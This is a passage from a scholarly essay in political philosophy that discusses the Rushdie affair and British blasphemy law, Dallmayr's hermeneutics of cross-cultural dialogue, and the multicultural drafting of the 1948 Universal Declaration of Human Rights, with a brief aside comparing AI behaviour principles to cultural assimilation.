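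This objection is strong against communal libel but weak against the article. Barry's common laws leave Rushdie free to ignore his critics, but that does not show that he should have. Parekh's reasons for listening to the protesters also hold whether or not they deserved to get what they demanded. However, Balakrishnan notes that Parekh thought India was right to ban the novel, and that view is open to Barry's objection. The danger of riots was real, but a government that bans books to prevent riots gives the most protection to the groups most likely to riot.

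Parekh also convened three workshops through the Commission, which published the reports in 1990 as *Law, Blasphemy and the Multi-Faith Society*, *Free Speech* and *Britain: A Plural Society*. The first workshop, which the Commission ran with the Inter Faith Network at Regent's College in London in September 1989, asked whether legal penalties or voluntary codes of conduct should protect religious feelings. Weller, who had worked for the Network, says the invitations carefully avoided assuming an answer. The workshop's report included a statement from the Friends of the Western Buddhist Order, who did not want blasphemy law to protect them and feared that a wider law might make Buddhism itself blasphemous, since Buddhists do not believe in a creator.

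Modood says the workshops' publications considerably raised the level of debate. The Buddhists' objection supports his claim, because it showed that extending the blasphemy law to every religion could harm one of them. But the first workshop met nearly a year after the novel appeared, and the Commission had no power to change the law.

Parekh's even-handedness did not reassure everyone it was meant to. In August 1992 the Muslim "parliament", an unelected assembly, called for the Commission's abolition. Cohen (1992) reports in *Muslim 'parliament' puts religion before race bias* that the assembly cited Parekh's praise for Rushdie's "tenderness, sensitivity and taste" as evidence of the Commission's hostility.

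### Who spoke for British Muslims

Ministers and journalists who wanted the Muslim view generally asked organizations, mainly the Bradford Council for Mosques and the UK Action Committee on Islamic Affairs, which activists had founded in October 1988 to campaign about the novel. These groups had real support, but British Muslims as a whole had never elected them. Their leaders also disagreed with other prominent Muslims. Kalim Siddiqui of the Muslim Institute defended the fatwa. Zaki Badawi, head of the Muslim College in London, called anyone who incited Rushdie's murder a criminal against God and said he would shelter Rushdie himself.

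Leaders can also be more moderate than the people they represent. Iqbal Sacranie of the UK Action Committee said that no influential Muslim leader had supported Khomeini's edict. Even if he was right about the leaders, the Harris poll suggests that young Muslims felt differently. A dialogue between Sacranie and the Home Office could have gone well and still left out the people most likely to be angry with the result.

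Women Against Fundamentalism began in May 1989 and brought together Southall Black Sisters, a refuge for Asian women, an organization of Iranian women and some Irish women. About forty of its members picketed the march on 27 May. One of them, Hannana Siddiqui, said of Rushdie that "his right to doubt and dissent is also my right to doubt and dissent". She wanted a secular state without blasphemy laws, and did not want "men and mullahs" to build her future. The group also disagreed with the mosques about separate religious schools, which it opposed.

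Other dissent was less organized. When white converts tried to interrupt *Iranian Nights*, a play about the affair at the Royal Court Theatre, other Muslims in the audience heckled them. A reporter in Bradford met Muslims who thought Rushdie was a Sufi saint. Malik (2018), in *After The Satanic Verses*, argues that many people came to regard secular Muslims as traitors to their culture and radical ones as more authentic. A convener who accepts that view excludes people from the dialogue for disagreeing with their community's leaders.

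The American philosopher Susan Moller Okin gave a general account of this problem in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1997). Much of what a minority's older male leaders want to protect concerns marriage, children and the home, where custom often gives them power over women. The state may therefore increase that power when it grants their requests. Okin wanted women to take a full part in any negotiation about group rights. She specified young women because older women often help enforce these customs.

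In *The Claims of Culture* (2002), the political philosopher Seyla Benhabib argued that outsiders see a culture as a single whole, while its members live with competing stories about what it requires. On this view, an official who asks "What do Muslims think of the novel?" favours whoever is willing to give a single answer for all Muslims.

In a reply to Okin, Parekh warned against assuming that women who defend their culture must be victims of it. He was right, and many Muslim women were surely as offended by the brothel scenes as their husbands were. Forty picketers, some of them not Muslim, also could not claim to represent Muslim women. But whichever side most of them would take, Okin's proposal gives Muslim women the chance to speak for themselves, which a meeting with mosque officials does not.

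A convener that invites dissenters must also decide how many to invite. If it allocates seats in proportion to opinion, Rushdie's Muslim defenders would get very few, judging by the poll. If it gives extra seats to those with the most to lose from a decision, women and secular Muslims might get more, but mosque leaders could reasonably complain that the convener had arranged the result. Neither method is neutral, but a convener can at least publish the reason for its choice and record the minority view along with the majority's.

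### What the courts and Parliament decided

The common-law offence of blasphemy had nearly fallen out of use when Mary Whitehouse, a Christian campaigner, privately prosecuted the newspaper *Gay News* in 1977 over a poem about a centurion's love for Christ. The House of Lords upheld the conviction in 1979. One of the judges, Lord Scarman, wrote that the law should also protect "the religious beliefs and feelings of non-Christians", as Malik (2012) recalls in *Beyond the sacred*. Muslims who wanted the law extended could therefore cite him.

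Opponents of the novel tried the courts first. On 13 February 1989, the day before the fatwa, a magistrate refused to issue a summons against Rushdie and his publisher. Abdul Hussain Choudhury, who organized the May march, challenged the refusal and won permission for a full hearing. In April 1990 the High Court ruled that the offence of blasphemy covered only Christianity and that judges should not extend it. The European Commission of Human Rights rejected his complaint the following year. Litigation alone had failed, but it made the inequality official. From then on, anyone defending the blasphemy law had to explain why it protected only one religion.

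Parliament could remove the inequality by extending the blasphemy law to every religion or by abolishing it. According to *Multicultural Liberals and the Rushdie Affair* (1999), the UK Action Committee dismissed abolition as "equality in indignity". In September 1992 the Commission for Racial Equality said that Parliament should do one or the other, and called for a new offence of incitement to religious hatred. A few weeks earlier, it had held that mainland Britain needed no religious laws. Cohen (1992) attributes the change to pressure from Muslims. The workshops may have contributed, but the timing suggests that pressure had more influence.

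It was easier to make the case for a hatred offence than for a blasphemy offence. The law against inciting racial hatred covered Jews and Sikhs, because the courts regarded them as ethnic groups, but not Muslims. The Labour government first proposed to close this gap after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the House of Lords removed the clause. A Lords committee then took evidence on the whole subject, which was the nearest Parliament came to a dialogue. Its members agreed that faiths deserved some protection, but not on what form it should take.

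Labour, which had lost many Muslim votes over the Iraq war, promised the offence again in its 2005 manifesto. The Muslim Council of Britain, which Sacranie then led, supported the bill. Comedians and writers, including Rushdie, campaigned against it. The Lords narrowed it heavily, and in January 2006 the Commons accepted their version, in one division by a single vote. The Racial and Religious Hatred Act covers only threatening words or behavior intended to stir up hatred, and it expressly protects ridicule, insult and abuse of religions, so it would not have applied to *The Satanic Verses*. The bill returned because of party politics, and its final form depended on a close vote. Years of public argument also had some influence, because the Act separates hatred of believers from mockery of beliefs, a distinction that critics of the bill had pressed throughout.

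Parliament abolished the offence of blasphemy in England and Wales in May 2008. The immediate cause was a Christian group's failed attempt to prosecute the BBC for broadcasting *Jerry Springer: The Opera*. Evan Harris, a Liberal Democrat MP, then proposed abolition in an amendment to a criminal justice bill. The government consulted the Church of England, which did not fight to keep the offence, and then introduced its own amendment.

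The abolition of the blasphemy law is the clearest example in the dispute of the majority giving up something of its own. Muslims had publicized the law's double standard more effectively than anyone, and by 2008 few politicians would defend it. According to Balakrishnan, Parekh had come to think abolition sensible. To that extent, the kind of argument he wanted helped change the law. However, the change took nineteen years, and Parliament chose the remedy that Women Against Fundamentalism had marched for and the UK Action Committee had rejected.

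## Dallmayr's method and his reading of the Spanish encounter with the Americas

Parekh's five steps are mainly about how a society decides what to allow. Members of Parliament could make such a decision, such as abolishing the blasphemy law, without ever seeing *The Satanic Verses* as a Muslim reader in Bradford saw it. Fred Dallmayr was more interested in what happens to people when they try to understand a way of life that is strange to them. He adapted Gadamer's account of understanding to encounters between civilizations and used it to judge one of the worst on record, the Spanish conquest of the Americas.

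### How understanding works, according to Gadamer

Gadamer's main book, *Truth and Method* (1960), is about how people can understand texts and works of art from the past. A passage from the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius, is a good test of his account. A duke boasts that one of his people is so upright that he testified against his own father for stealing a sheep. Confucius replies that among his own people, fathers cover up for their sons and sons for their fathers, and that uprightness lies in doing so.

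A reader in London comes to this passage with expectations, which Gadamer called prejudgments. She probably assumes that an upright person tells the authorities the truth, so Confucius seems to be excusing a crime. Gadamer thought nobody could clear away all such assumptions before starting, as many Enlightenment writers hoped to do, because a reader without expectations would have no idea what the passage might be about. She can only notice when her expectations don't fit and be ready to change them.

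Her prejudgments belong to a horizon, which is everything she can see from where she stands. Hers includes police forces and independent courts, while Confucius's included family duties that he regarded as the root of political order. Horizons move as people move, so no one is confined to a fixed one. Healy (2013), in *Overcoming Incommensurability Through Intercultural Dialogue*, quotes Gadamer's claim that a world formed in language is "always open to every possible insight" to argue against the idea that cultures are incommensurable, meaning that they share no measure for comparing them. He also cites the philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued that we could not recognize other people as speaking and thinking unless their view of the world overlapped with ours in important ways. These arguments show that some understanding is always possible, but not that it will be good enough to settle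 a dispute.

The reader makes progress through what Gadamer called question and answer. He took from the English philosopher R. G. Collingwood the idea that nobody understands a statement until they know which question it answers. Confucius's reply sounds corrupt as an answer to whether witnesses should tell the truth in court, but serious as an answer to what a son owes his father when the state wants to punish him. Once the reader has found that second question, she has to consider whether she would report her own father over a sheep. She may also remember that English courts usually cannot compel a wife to testify against her husband, and German courts cannot compel a son to testify against his father. European law already allows for something like Confucius's concern, though she had never connected it with honesty.

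In the fusion of horizons, the reader weighs considerations from both standpoints when she judges the case. The two sides need not end up agreeing, so "fusion" is a slightly misleading word. She may still think the son should testify, but she now sees that something of value is lost if he does, and she would have to say why that loss is justified.

The *Analects* is a harder case than most of Gadamer's own. A German reading Plato already shares a past with the text, because Plato helped form German thought. Confucius had little influence on the thought of a reader in London. The theologian Raimundo Panikkar, whom Dallmayr cited, called interpretation between traditions that grew up separately in different places "diatopical" hermeneutics. An interpreter working between such traditions has less reason to trust that she has found the right question, and needs someone from the other tradition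 to correct her.

### A hermeneutics of difference

The reader would be wrong to conclude that Confucius believed in a witness's privilege, because that would replace his view with an idea from English law. A privilege is a permission that the state grants to a witness, whereas Confucius thought that uprightness required covering up for a father.

Healy finds the same mistake in a debate among philosophers about the Azande of central Africa, who consulted oracles and believed in witchcraft. Some philosophers judged these practices by the standards of Western logic and science, and so found them inferior. Peter Winch replied that this was a category mistake, since the Azande were not trying to do science. Healy discusses two proposed rules for interpreting such practices. Under the "principle of charity", interpreters assume that other people are mostly like themselves, which hides differences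 they might learn from. Under the "principle of humanity", they need only find other people intelligible, but a practice can be intelligible and still look like a poor substitute for one of their own. Healy wants interpreters to start from "comparable validity", the working assumption that the other culture's standards may be as significant as their own.

In *Beyond Orientalism* (1996), Dallmayr called his approach a "hermeneutics of difference", which respects otherness without assimilating it. He developed it by reading Gadamer together with the French philosopher Jacques Derrida. When the two met in Paris in 1981, Derrida asked whether the good will to understand another person might conceal a will to master them. Gadamer answered that Derrida presumably wanted his listeners to understand the question. Dallmayr shared Gadamer's confidence that conversation can change the people in it,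 and Derrida's suspicion that one side may end up absorbing the other. On this approach, the reader of Confucius should hold on to whatever doesn't fit her own categories and keep using it to question them.

Western thinkers can respect difference without abandoning their own concepts. According to Patton's *Book Review* (2001), Dallmayr built on the work of Wilhelm Halbfass, a German scholar of Indian philosophy, who warned that "the self-abrogation of Eurocentrism is at the same time its ultimate affirmation". If Europeans dismiss European ideas on their own, they are still the only ones deciding which ideas count. Dallmayr therefore examined Indian and European thinkers with tools from both traditions. In Patton's summary, the Indian philosopher Sarvepalli Radhakrishnan leaned towards an inadvertent blending of Indian and Western thought, while J. L. Mehta moved back and forth between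 them. Mehta's practice is closer to a "hermeneutics of difference", because blending the two traditions leaves neither side anything to learn from the other.

Dallmayr's picture of good conversation is unusually gentle. In *Conversation across boundaries*, Dallmayr (2002) borrowed from the English philosopher Michael Oakeshott to call it "an unrehearsed intellectual adventure". He wrote that it may contain "passages of argument" but is not a discourse in which speakers raise rational claims against each other. This suits two scholars reading the Vedas together much better than it suits a woman who wants her community to stop circumcising girls, because she has a claim to make and wants others to accept it.

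### Seven modes of encounter and the Spanish conquest

Dallmayr opened *Beyond Orientalism* with the essay "Modes of Cross-Cultural Encounter: Reflections on 1492". It arranges seven modes of encounter between cultures from the most oppressive to the most liberating. Each has clear historical examples.

1. In conquest, one people takes another's land and rules it by force. Hernán Cortés and his native allies destroyed the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in 1521.
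2. In conversion, one side brings its faith to the other as the truth. Twelve Franciscan friars reached Mexico in 1524 for this purpose.
3. In assimilation, people have to give up their way of life for the dominant society's. The Carlisle school in Pennsylvania, which opened in 1879, cut Native American children's hair and punished them for speaking their own languages.
4. In partial assimilation, or cultural borrowing, a society takes some foreign elements and leaves others. Japan modelled much of its 1889 constitution on Prussia's, but its first articles declared the emperor sacred.
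5. In minimal engagement, which Dallmayr associated with liberalism, groups live side by side under common rules and otherwise leave one another alone. Catholics in seventeenth-century Amsterdam could hold Mass as long as the church looked like a private house from the street.
6. In conflict, a subordinate group fights back. Enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue rebelled in 1791, and their successors founded Haiti in 1804.
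7. In dialogue, each side lets the other question it. From 1575 the Mughal emperor Akbar held religious debates at his court, first among Muslims and later with Hindus, Jains, Zoroastrians and Jesuits.

Dallmayr's reading of the Spanish conquest drew on *The Conquest of America* by the Bulgarian-French critic Tzvetan Todorov. Todorov's portrait of Cortés is disturbing because Cortés understood the Aztecs rather well. He had an excellent interpreter, the Nahua woman Malintzin, and he learned which neighbouring peoples hated the Aztecs and might join him. He also wrote admiringly to his king about the markets and buildings of Tenochtitlan. In Gadamer's terms, he asked many questions about the Aztecs but never let any of them make him question himself. His example shows that people can know and admire another culture and still destroy it.

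The friar Bartolomé de las Casas spent decades defending the native peoples. Todorov argued that Las Casas loved them but for a long time knew them less well than Cortés did, because he saw them as gentle souls who were already nearly Christian. He considered them equals because he thought they were like him. Later he argued that Aztecs who sacrificed human beings were offering the most precious thing they had to a being they sincerely took for God. He did not approve of human sacrifice, but he had found the question it answered, which is about as close as any Spaniard of the time came to understanding in Gadamer's sense.

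Las Casas used this argument at Valladolid, where a panel of theologians and jurists met in 1550 and 1551 to consider whether the wars of conquest were just. Charles V had ordered new conquests halted until the panel met. The humanist Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda defended the wars. The Argentine-Mexican philosopher Enrique Dussel opens "Critique of the Myth of Modernity", a chapter of *The Invention of the Americas* (1995), with a passage in which Sepúlveda claims that the native peoples are "by nature servants" who refuse the rule of their betters. Las Casas read his reply aloud for five days. The panel never issued a joint verdict. No one from the Americas addressed it, so the most searching debate about the conquest took place entirely among Spaniards. Dussel treats it as the furthest that European self-criticism reached, and leaves the indigenous view of 1492 to a separate chapter.

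Aztecs did take part in an earlier exchange, in 1524, when the twelve Franciscans explained their faith to a group of nobles and priests. According to an account that the friar Bernardino de Sahagún compiled forty years later from older papers, the priests answered courteously that this was a new teaching and that it troubled them. They said it was enough to have lost their power to rule, and that they would rather die than abandon their gods. Sahagún may well have improved the speeches. If his account is roughly accurate, the priests spoke frankly to people who listened politely but had no intention of changing anything. The meeting belongs under conversion, even though it consisted of talk, because only one side's beliefs were open to revision.

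Exporting a norm can therefore fall under several of these modes. If its advocates try to persuade others that the norm is true, they resemble missionaries. If they make schooling or trade conditional on it, they are closer to the Carlisle school. If the receiving society adopts the norm for its own reasons, as Japan did with parts of Prussia's constitution, the society is borrowing.

Dallmayr did not write about AI developers, so extending his list to them is an inference. A single document of behavior principles seems closest to a mild form of assimilation. Whenever the woman in Karachi asks for help, the answers put her own choice of husband before her parents' wishes, though nobody has argued with her for that priority. A developer might prefer to call this minimal engagement, since users remain free to live as they like. That description fits a system that declines to take sides, but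 it is less convincing for one that gives advice. The category also depends partly on the user, who is borrowing if she takes the system's help with her tax return and ignores its views on marriage.

### Three kinds of dialogue

Ten years after the book, Dallmayr (2006) divided dialogue into three kinds in *Civilizational dialogue versus war talk*, a talk he gave in Cairo. In pragmatic-strategic communication, each party bargains for its own interests, as in trade or disarmament negotiations, and may manipulate or deceive. In moral-universal discourse, the parties look for rules that bind everybody, such as the Geneva Conventions. In ethical-hermeneutical dialogue, they try to understand each other's histories, faiths and hopes. His examples of the third kind included interfaith meetings, student exchanges and the organizations for dialogue between civilizations in which he took part.

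He adapted this scheme from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, but disagreed with him about the third kind. According to Dallmayr, Habermas treated ethics in the tradition of Aristotle and Hegel as only a description of people's customs. Dallmayr answered that Aristotle's and Hegel's ethics both contain an "ought", because a tradition also includes an idea of the good life that its members may be failing to live by. In dialogue, members can therefore do more than describe their habits to outsiders. They can also use their tradition's standards to criticize their own practice, as Christian abolitionists did when they cited the Bible against slave owners who also quoted it.

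In the Cairo talk, Dallmayr also accepted universal rules. He said that the Geneva Conventions are mandatory whatever terms a government uses, and that humanity's conscience has reached a level below which we dare not fall. His reason was that most governments and, he believed, most people accept such norms. So he would not have reopened the question of whether torture is permissible out of politeness to those who practice it. But acceptance by governments is weaker evidence than he suggested, because many of those governments had never consulted their people.

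Wilkinson (2001), in *Studying the History of Intercivilizational Dialogues*, concluded that real encounters between civilizations rarely showed the equality of status, mutual respect or mutual understanding that the third kind calls for, and that most are examples to avoid. Wilkinson also points out that the participants are persons, not cultures. Both remarks apply to Akbar's debates, one of the more attractive cases. The Jesuits spoke for themselves and their order rather than for Europe, and nobody in the room was the emperor's equal. Wilkinson's finding does not refute Dallmayr, who offered dialogue as something to work towards, but it does mean that Dallmayr had few past successes to cite.

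### Where Dallmayr and Parekh differ

Dallmayr cited Parekh's *Rethinking Multiculturalism*, and the two men agreed on much, but their approaches differ when a decision is needed. In the argument over polygamy, Parekh's procedure specifies who must defend what, and which values prevail if the argument fails. It can produce a decision without either side understanding the other any better. A conversation of Dallmayr's kind might lead a monogamous couple to notice how recent and local their ideal of marrying for love is, or a man with two wives to see why outsiders doubt that his first wife freely agreed. But the registrar of marriages would still have no instructions, because Dallmayr proposed no vote or fallback rule to supply them.

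Given his aims, this is a limit rather than an error. Dallmayr believed ethical dialogue is the kind most likely to change how people behave, because it reaches their deeper motives. He gave little evidence for this, but it is plausible. Parekh's procedure calls for the majority to treat its values as open to question, but does not explain how people who have always taken those values for granted would come to do that. It therefore depends on something like Gadamer's account.

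### The case for comparative political theory

Dallmayr wanted political theorists to work this way as well. In *Beyond Monologue*, Dallmayr (2004) addressed the American profession, whose students mostly read Western authors from Plato onwards. He proposed to replace or supplement this "rehearsal of routinized canons" with theory that crosses cultures. His first argument was geopolitical. Societies now affect one another so closely that a theorist who consults only one of their traditions and claims to speak for humanity is delivering a monologue. His second was intellectual, since European philosophers, including Gadamer, had themselves come to doubt that anyone can reason without a particular standpoint.

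*Enemy in the Mirror* (1999), by the political theorist Roxanne Euben, is one of the works Dallmayr cited and shows what the results can look like. Euben read the Egyptian Islamist Sayyid Qutb alongside Western critics of modern rationalism and found that they shared many of his worries about a world without moral foundations. A reader who had thought of Qutb only as a fanatic learns something about both him and discontent in the West. Dallmayr's own experiments were more speculative. Patton thought the most creative chapter of *Beyond Orientalism* was the one that uses the Buddhist concept of emptiness to suggest that sovereignty might be an "empty space" through which different political bodies move. This is an interesting way to think about power, but it gives little guidance on how to use it.

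Dallmayr ended *Beyond Monologue* with replies to critical queries. The obvious worry is that a theorist who listens to every tradition will lose the ability to judge any of them. He held that the choice is between two kinds of universality. Western theorists had usually claimed theirs in advance, whereas he wanted one that people would reach through exchange. The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, another of his sources, had called this a "lateral" universal, which people build by testing themselves against others instead of looking down on them. It resembles Parekh's pluralist universalism but starts without a list of values. As for the Western canon, the words "or supplement" allow Plato to stay on the syllabus, and Dallmayr cited European thinkers throughout his career.

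In 2009 the political theorist Andrew March asked what makes comparative political theory comparative. He argued that theorists who want to read more widely can add books to the canon, but those who want to compare should explain why a text counts as alien. This is awkward for Dallmayr because one of his favourite non-Western thinkers, the tenth-century philosopher Alfarabi, drew heavily on Plato for his "virtuous city". March thought the best reason for comparison was a real conflict of norms between distinct and coherent doctrines, which the theorist should then evaluate. In his own book *Islam and Liberal Citizenship*, he asks whether Muslims can find reasons within orthodox Islamic doctrine to be loyal citizens of a liberal state.

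March's version is more useful to anyone who has to write rules, because it might show whether believers could accept a particular norm and on what grounds. But a defender of Dallmayr can reply that the liberal has already chosen the question, so Muslims have to say whether they can accept liberal citizenship without liberals having to say whether they can accept anything in return. Alfarabi's debt to Plato is also less of a problem than it looks, because it suggests that "the West" and "Islam" were never as separate as the name of the field implies. A theorist who accepts this, though, should talk less about otherness.

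Other critics question who does the comparing. Leigh Jenco, who studies Chinese political thought, argued in 2007 that calls for cross-cultural dialogue tend to bring in Chinese voices while keeping Western methods of interpretation. She proposed learning from Chinese scholars how to read a text as well as what to read. Chinese thinkers had also long been making such comparisons without American professors. Yan Fu translated John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* into Chinese in 1903 and gave it a title about the boundary between the rights of the individual and those of the group, which suggests he thought the book was about where that boundary lies. Pohl (2012), in *Chinese and Western Values*, adds that dialogue presupposes equal partners, but differences in power and the use of English make it unequal. Dallmayr could accept all these points as improvements to his proposal, but they weaken any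 suggestion that dialogue started when Western theorists took an interest in it.

### Habermas's objection that tradition can hide power

Gadamer valued tradition because it supplies the prejudgments that all understanding requires. In a 1967 review of *Truth and Method*, Habermas objected that language and customs are also shaped by domination. A conversation can end in agreement because one party has learned never to raise certain subjects. A mother might say, as her own mother did, that she circumcised her daughter willingly. A visitor who patiently applied Gadamer's method might understand her reasons perfectly and still miss that she would have lost everything by refusing. Habermas therefore wanted a theory of how power distorts communication, which an observer could use to question an agreement that the participants think is free.

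Gadamer replied that the critic is inside a tradition too. Habermas had compared his critic to a psychoanalyst, who sees what the patient cannot. Gadamer objected that a patient asks for treatment, while nobody has appointed the social theorist as doctor to his fellow citizens. This is a good reply to a foreign critic whose theory is backed by an army, as with Sepúlveda, who thought he understood the Aztecs' true interests better than they did. It is less helpful in the mother's case, because she may well be under pressure whether or not the visitor has any authority to say so.

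Dallmayr added a subtype to the three kinds of dialogue. In agonal dialogue, people confront each other with past and present injustices and may seek redress. His example was South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which heard victims in public and could give amnesty to perpetrators of political crimes who told the truth. He classed agonal dialogue under ethical dialogue because it aims at reconciliation rather than revenge.

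So the charge that Dallmayr ignored power is unfair. However, the South African commission began its hearings in 1996, two years after apartheid ended. An election had already transferred power, and perpetrators came forward partly because the law offered them amnesty in exchange. Agonal dialogue seems to work best once the stronger party can no longer walk away. It also requires victims to know that they have a grievance, and Habermas worried most about those who don't. Healy tries to compromise with him by widening hermeneutics to include the cultural criticism that Habermas and Michel Foucault practised. In the mother's case, this would mean talking to her alone, asking what happened to women who refused, and then letting her respond to the suspicion herself.

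### Whether dialogue is itself parochial

The liberal reply to Parekh, that a dialogue between equals may already rest on a liberal rule, also applies to Dallmayr's side. Healy makes productive dialogue conditional on two commitments, comparable validity and "dialogical equality". A scholar who believes that his scripture is God's final word would have to treat a stranger's norms as possibly just as valid, and village elders would have to talk with their granddaughters as equals. Pohl observes that Western values grew out of Christianity and now spread in secular form as if they belonged to everyone. A critic could easily say the same about the ideal of open and equal conversation, which draws on Socrates and the European Enlightenment.

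Defenders of dialogue can point to similar ideals outside the West. In the third century BC the Indian emperor Ashoka told his subjects, in an edict carved in rock, to honour other people's sects and to be restrained in praising their own. The *Nyaya Sutra*, an ancient Indian text on logic, separates debate aimed at truth from debate aimed only at victory, a distinction Dallmayr would have liked. These examples are good evidence that openness is not a Western invention, but weaker evidence that equality is not, since Ashoka was giving orders and the learned debaters of ancient India were mostly high-caste men.

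Another reply is to require less of participants. The scholar can take part without conceding that his scripture might be wrong. His interpretation of it is open to revision, as disagreements among scholars within every scriptural religion show, and that seems enough for a real exchange. The elders are harder to accommodate. If the convener insists on equality, they may stay at home, and if it defers to their custom, the granddaughters will not speak, which is how Okin feared such negotiations would go. Separate meetings might solve the problem in practice, but the convener would still have decided that the young women's views count, and it should admit that it brought this norm to the dialogue rather than finding it there.

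The strongest philosophical reply is that an idea's origin does not settle whether it is right. Algebra developed in Baghdad, and it is just as valid in Peru. But Rawls's defenders can say the same about public reason, so Dallmayr's side cannot rely on this argument and also dismiss public reason because of its origins. If dialogue has an advantage, it must be that it fixes less beforehand and lets participants change the rest more easily. Public reason specifies in advance which kinds of reason can justify a law. Dialogue needs a rule about who may speak and an expectation that others will answer, and a participant who finds even those terms foreign can say so at the first meeting.

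## Human rights in 1948 and the dispute over Asian values

Between January 1947 and December 1948, delegates to the United Nations wrote the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, a list of rights meant to hold for everyone. It is probably the most influential text that people from different traditions have negotiated. Drafting it was also a more practical test of dialogue than Akbar's religious debates, because the delegates had to agree on the wording.

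### UNESCO's survey and Maritain's remark

UNESCO, the UN agency for education and culture, wanted to give the new declaration a philosophical basis. Early in 1947 it sent a questionnaire about human rights to scholars and public figures, and several dozen replied. Gandhi wrote that his illiterate mother had taught him that rights come from duties well done. The Chinese philosopher Lo Chung-shu answered that thinkers in his country had seldom discussed human rights as Europeans did, but had long held that a people may overthrow an oppressive ruler. A committee of philosophers then drew up a list of rights that it thought the traditions could agree on.

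In his 1949 introduction to the published replies, the French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain described a UNESCO meeting where someone was astonished that champions of opposed ideologies had accepted the same list of rights. They answered, "we agree about the rights but on condition that no one asks us why". Maritain thought the reasons mattered. In *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights*, the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor (1996) quotes him as "quite certain" that his own justification was the only one with a firm foundation in truth. He could still agree in practice with people equally certain of theirs.

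Maritain was not one of the Declaration's drafters, though writers often repeat the remark as if it described the drafting. The UN Commission on Human Rights, which was responsible for the text, declined even to circulate UNESCO's report. The anthropologist Mark Goodale, who republished the replies to UNESCO's survey in *Letters to the Contrary* (2018), found that most came from Western Europe and North America. So the survey is weak evidence that the world agreed about rights, whether or not it agreed on the reasons for them.

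### P. C. Chang and Article 1

Eleanor Roosevelt, the widow of President Franklin Roosevelt, chaired the Commission. Its two most philosophical members were P. C. Chang, a Chinese playwright and diplomat, and Charles Malik, a Lebanese Christian who had taught philosophy in Beirut. They argued about foundations from the start. When Roosevelt had them to tea in February 1947, Chang suggested that the UN's staff spend a few months studying Confucius. John Humphrey, a Canadian lawyer on that staff, wrote the first draft, and the French jurist René Cassin reworked it. A committee of delegates from eight countries then reviewed his version.

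An early version of Article 1 described all men as brothers endowed with reason. Chang thought reason was not enough. He wanted to add an idea he translated literally as "two-man-mindedness", and offered "sympathy" as a possible English equivalent. He almost certainly meant *ren*, the central virtue of Confucian ethics, whose written character combines the signs for "person" and "two". A being with reason alone might care for nobody, whereas *ren* consists in how people respond to each other. The committee accepted his point and chose the word "conscience", so the final text describes human beings as "endowed with reason and conscience".

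"Conscience" was a poor translation. In English, it means a person's inner sense of whether she has done wrong, which she would still have on the island. Chang changed the clause, but few English readers would learn from it what he meant. The article's closing appeal to "a spirit of brotherhood" is closer to his meaning.

In the autumn of 1948, a larger committee of the General Assembly debated the draft in more than eighty meetings. Brazil proposed adding that human beings are created in the image of God. Chang replied that the Chinese people made up a large part of humanity and had traditions unlike those of the Christian West, yet he had not asked the committee to write Chinese ideals into the text. He hoped others would show the same restraint. Brazil withdrew the amendment, and the committee also deleted the words "by nature", which could have suggested that human reason and conscience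 came from nature instead. The drafters did roughly what Maritain's anecdote describes, except that they first discussed why people have rights and found that they disagreed.

Another change came from Hansa Mehta, the Indian delegate, who objected to the phrase "all men". Roosevelt thought it obvious that "men" included women, but Mehta feared that some governments would take it literally, and the article now begins with "all human beings". Her role counts against the view that the West supplied the idea of equality in 1948 and other countries merely received it.

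Chang had earned his doctorate at Columbia and Malik his at Harvard, so a critic could fairly say that the committee heard from the Chinese and Arabs who found it easiest to talk to Americans. That limits what the two men could claim to represent, but it does not make Chang's Confucianism any less genuine.

### The vote and the missing countries

The General Assembly adopted the Declaration on 10 December 1948 by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions. Six came from communist states, which complained, among other things, that the text did too little to protect national sovereignty. South Africa also abstained, because it was beginning to build apartheid and could not accept racial equality.

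The eighth abstention came from Saudi Arabia. Michael Ignatieff, writing in Foreign Affairs, traces it to objections to Article 16, on equal rights in marriage, and Article 18, on freedom of religion. The Saudi delegation particularly disliked the freedom to change one's religion. But the Muslim-majority countries of Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Syria, Turkey, Afghanistan and Pakistan all voted in favour. Pakistan's foreign minister, Muhammad Zafrulla Khan, defended Article 18 with a verse from the Quran that lets people choose whether to believe.

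The two men who argued publicly about Islam and conversion were unusual representatives of the religion. Jamil Baroody, who put the Saudi case, was a Lebanese Christian. Khan was an Ahmadi, a member of a movement that many Muslims regard as heretical. In 1974 Pakistan amended its constitution to classify Ahmadis as non-Muslims. The two men's backgrounds show that the country a delegate represents is weak evidence of whose views he brings, though they don't affect the quality of the arguments.

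The UN then had only 58 members, four of them African: Egypt, Ethiopia, Liberia and South Africa. Nigerians, Algerians and Vietnamese had no delegates of their own. Britain, France, Belgium and the Netherlands voted for universal rights while ruling much of Africa and Asia. Nine days after the vote, Dutch troops attacked the Indonesian republic to restore colonial control.

Many of the peoples absent in 1948 endorsed the Declaration later. At Bandung in 1955, 29 Asian and African governments called it a common standard for all nations. In 1960 the General Assembly, which by then had many more African members, told all states to observe it in the same resolution that demanded an end to colonialism. Those endorsements count against the charge that the text was simply imposed. But these governments could only accept or reject a finished text. No Nigerian, for example, had the chance to help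 shape its wording in 1948, as Chang and Mehta did.

### Parekh's criticism of the Declaration

Parekh accepted that some values are universal but did not think the Declaration had stated them properly. According to Kolodziejczyk's summary, Parekh considered it liberal in spirit and design, and therefore not universally valid. He also objected that it makes the state alone responsible for respecting the rights and implementing them.

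Suppose a young wife's in-laws take her wages and keep her from visiting her parents. A lawyer who thinks only of the state will ask whether the government failed to protect her. Her neighbours may think first of what the in-laws owe her as family, and they might well get her wages back sooner. In Parekh's view, a global text that puts every obligation on the state leaves out the people most of us depend on.

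Kolodziejczyk replies that Parekh ignored when the Declaration was written. Three years after the Second World War, states seemed the main threat to human rights, so the drafters had good reason to bind them first. Parekh also argued that the Declaration's values depend on institutions that liberal states had developed. Kolodziejczyk thinks this argument risks treating democracy as belonging to the West, though Parekh did not intend this.

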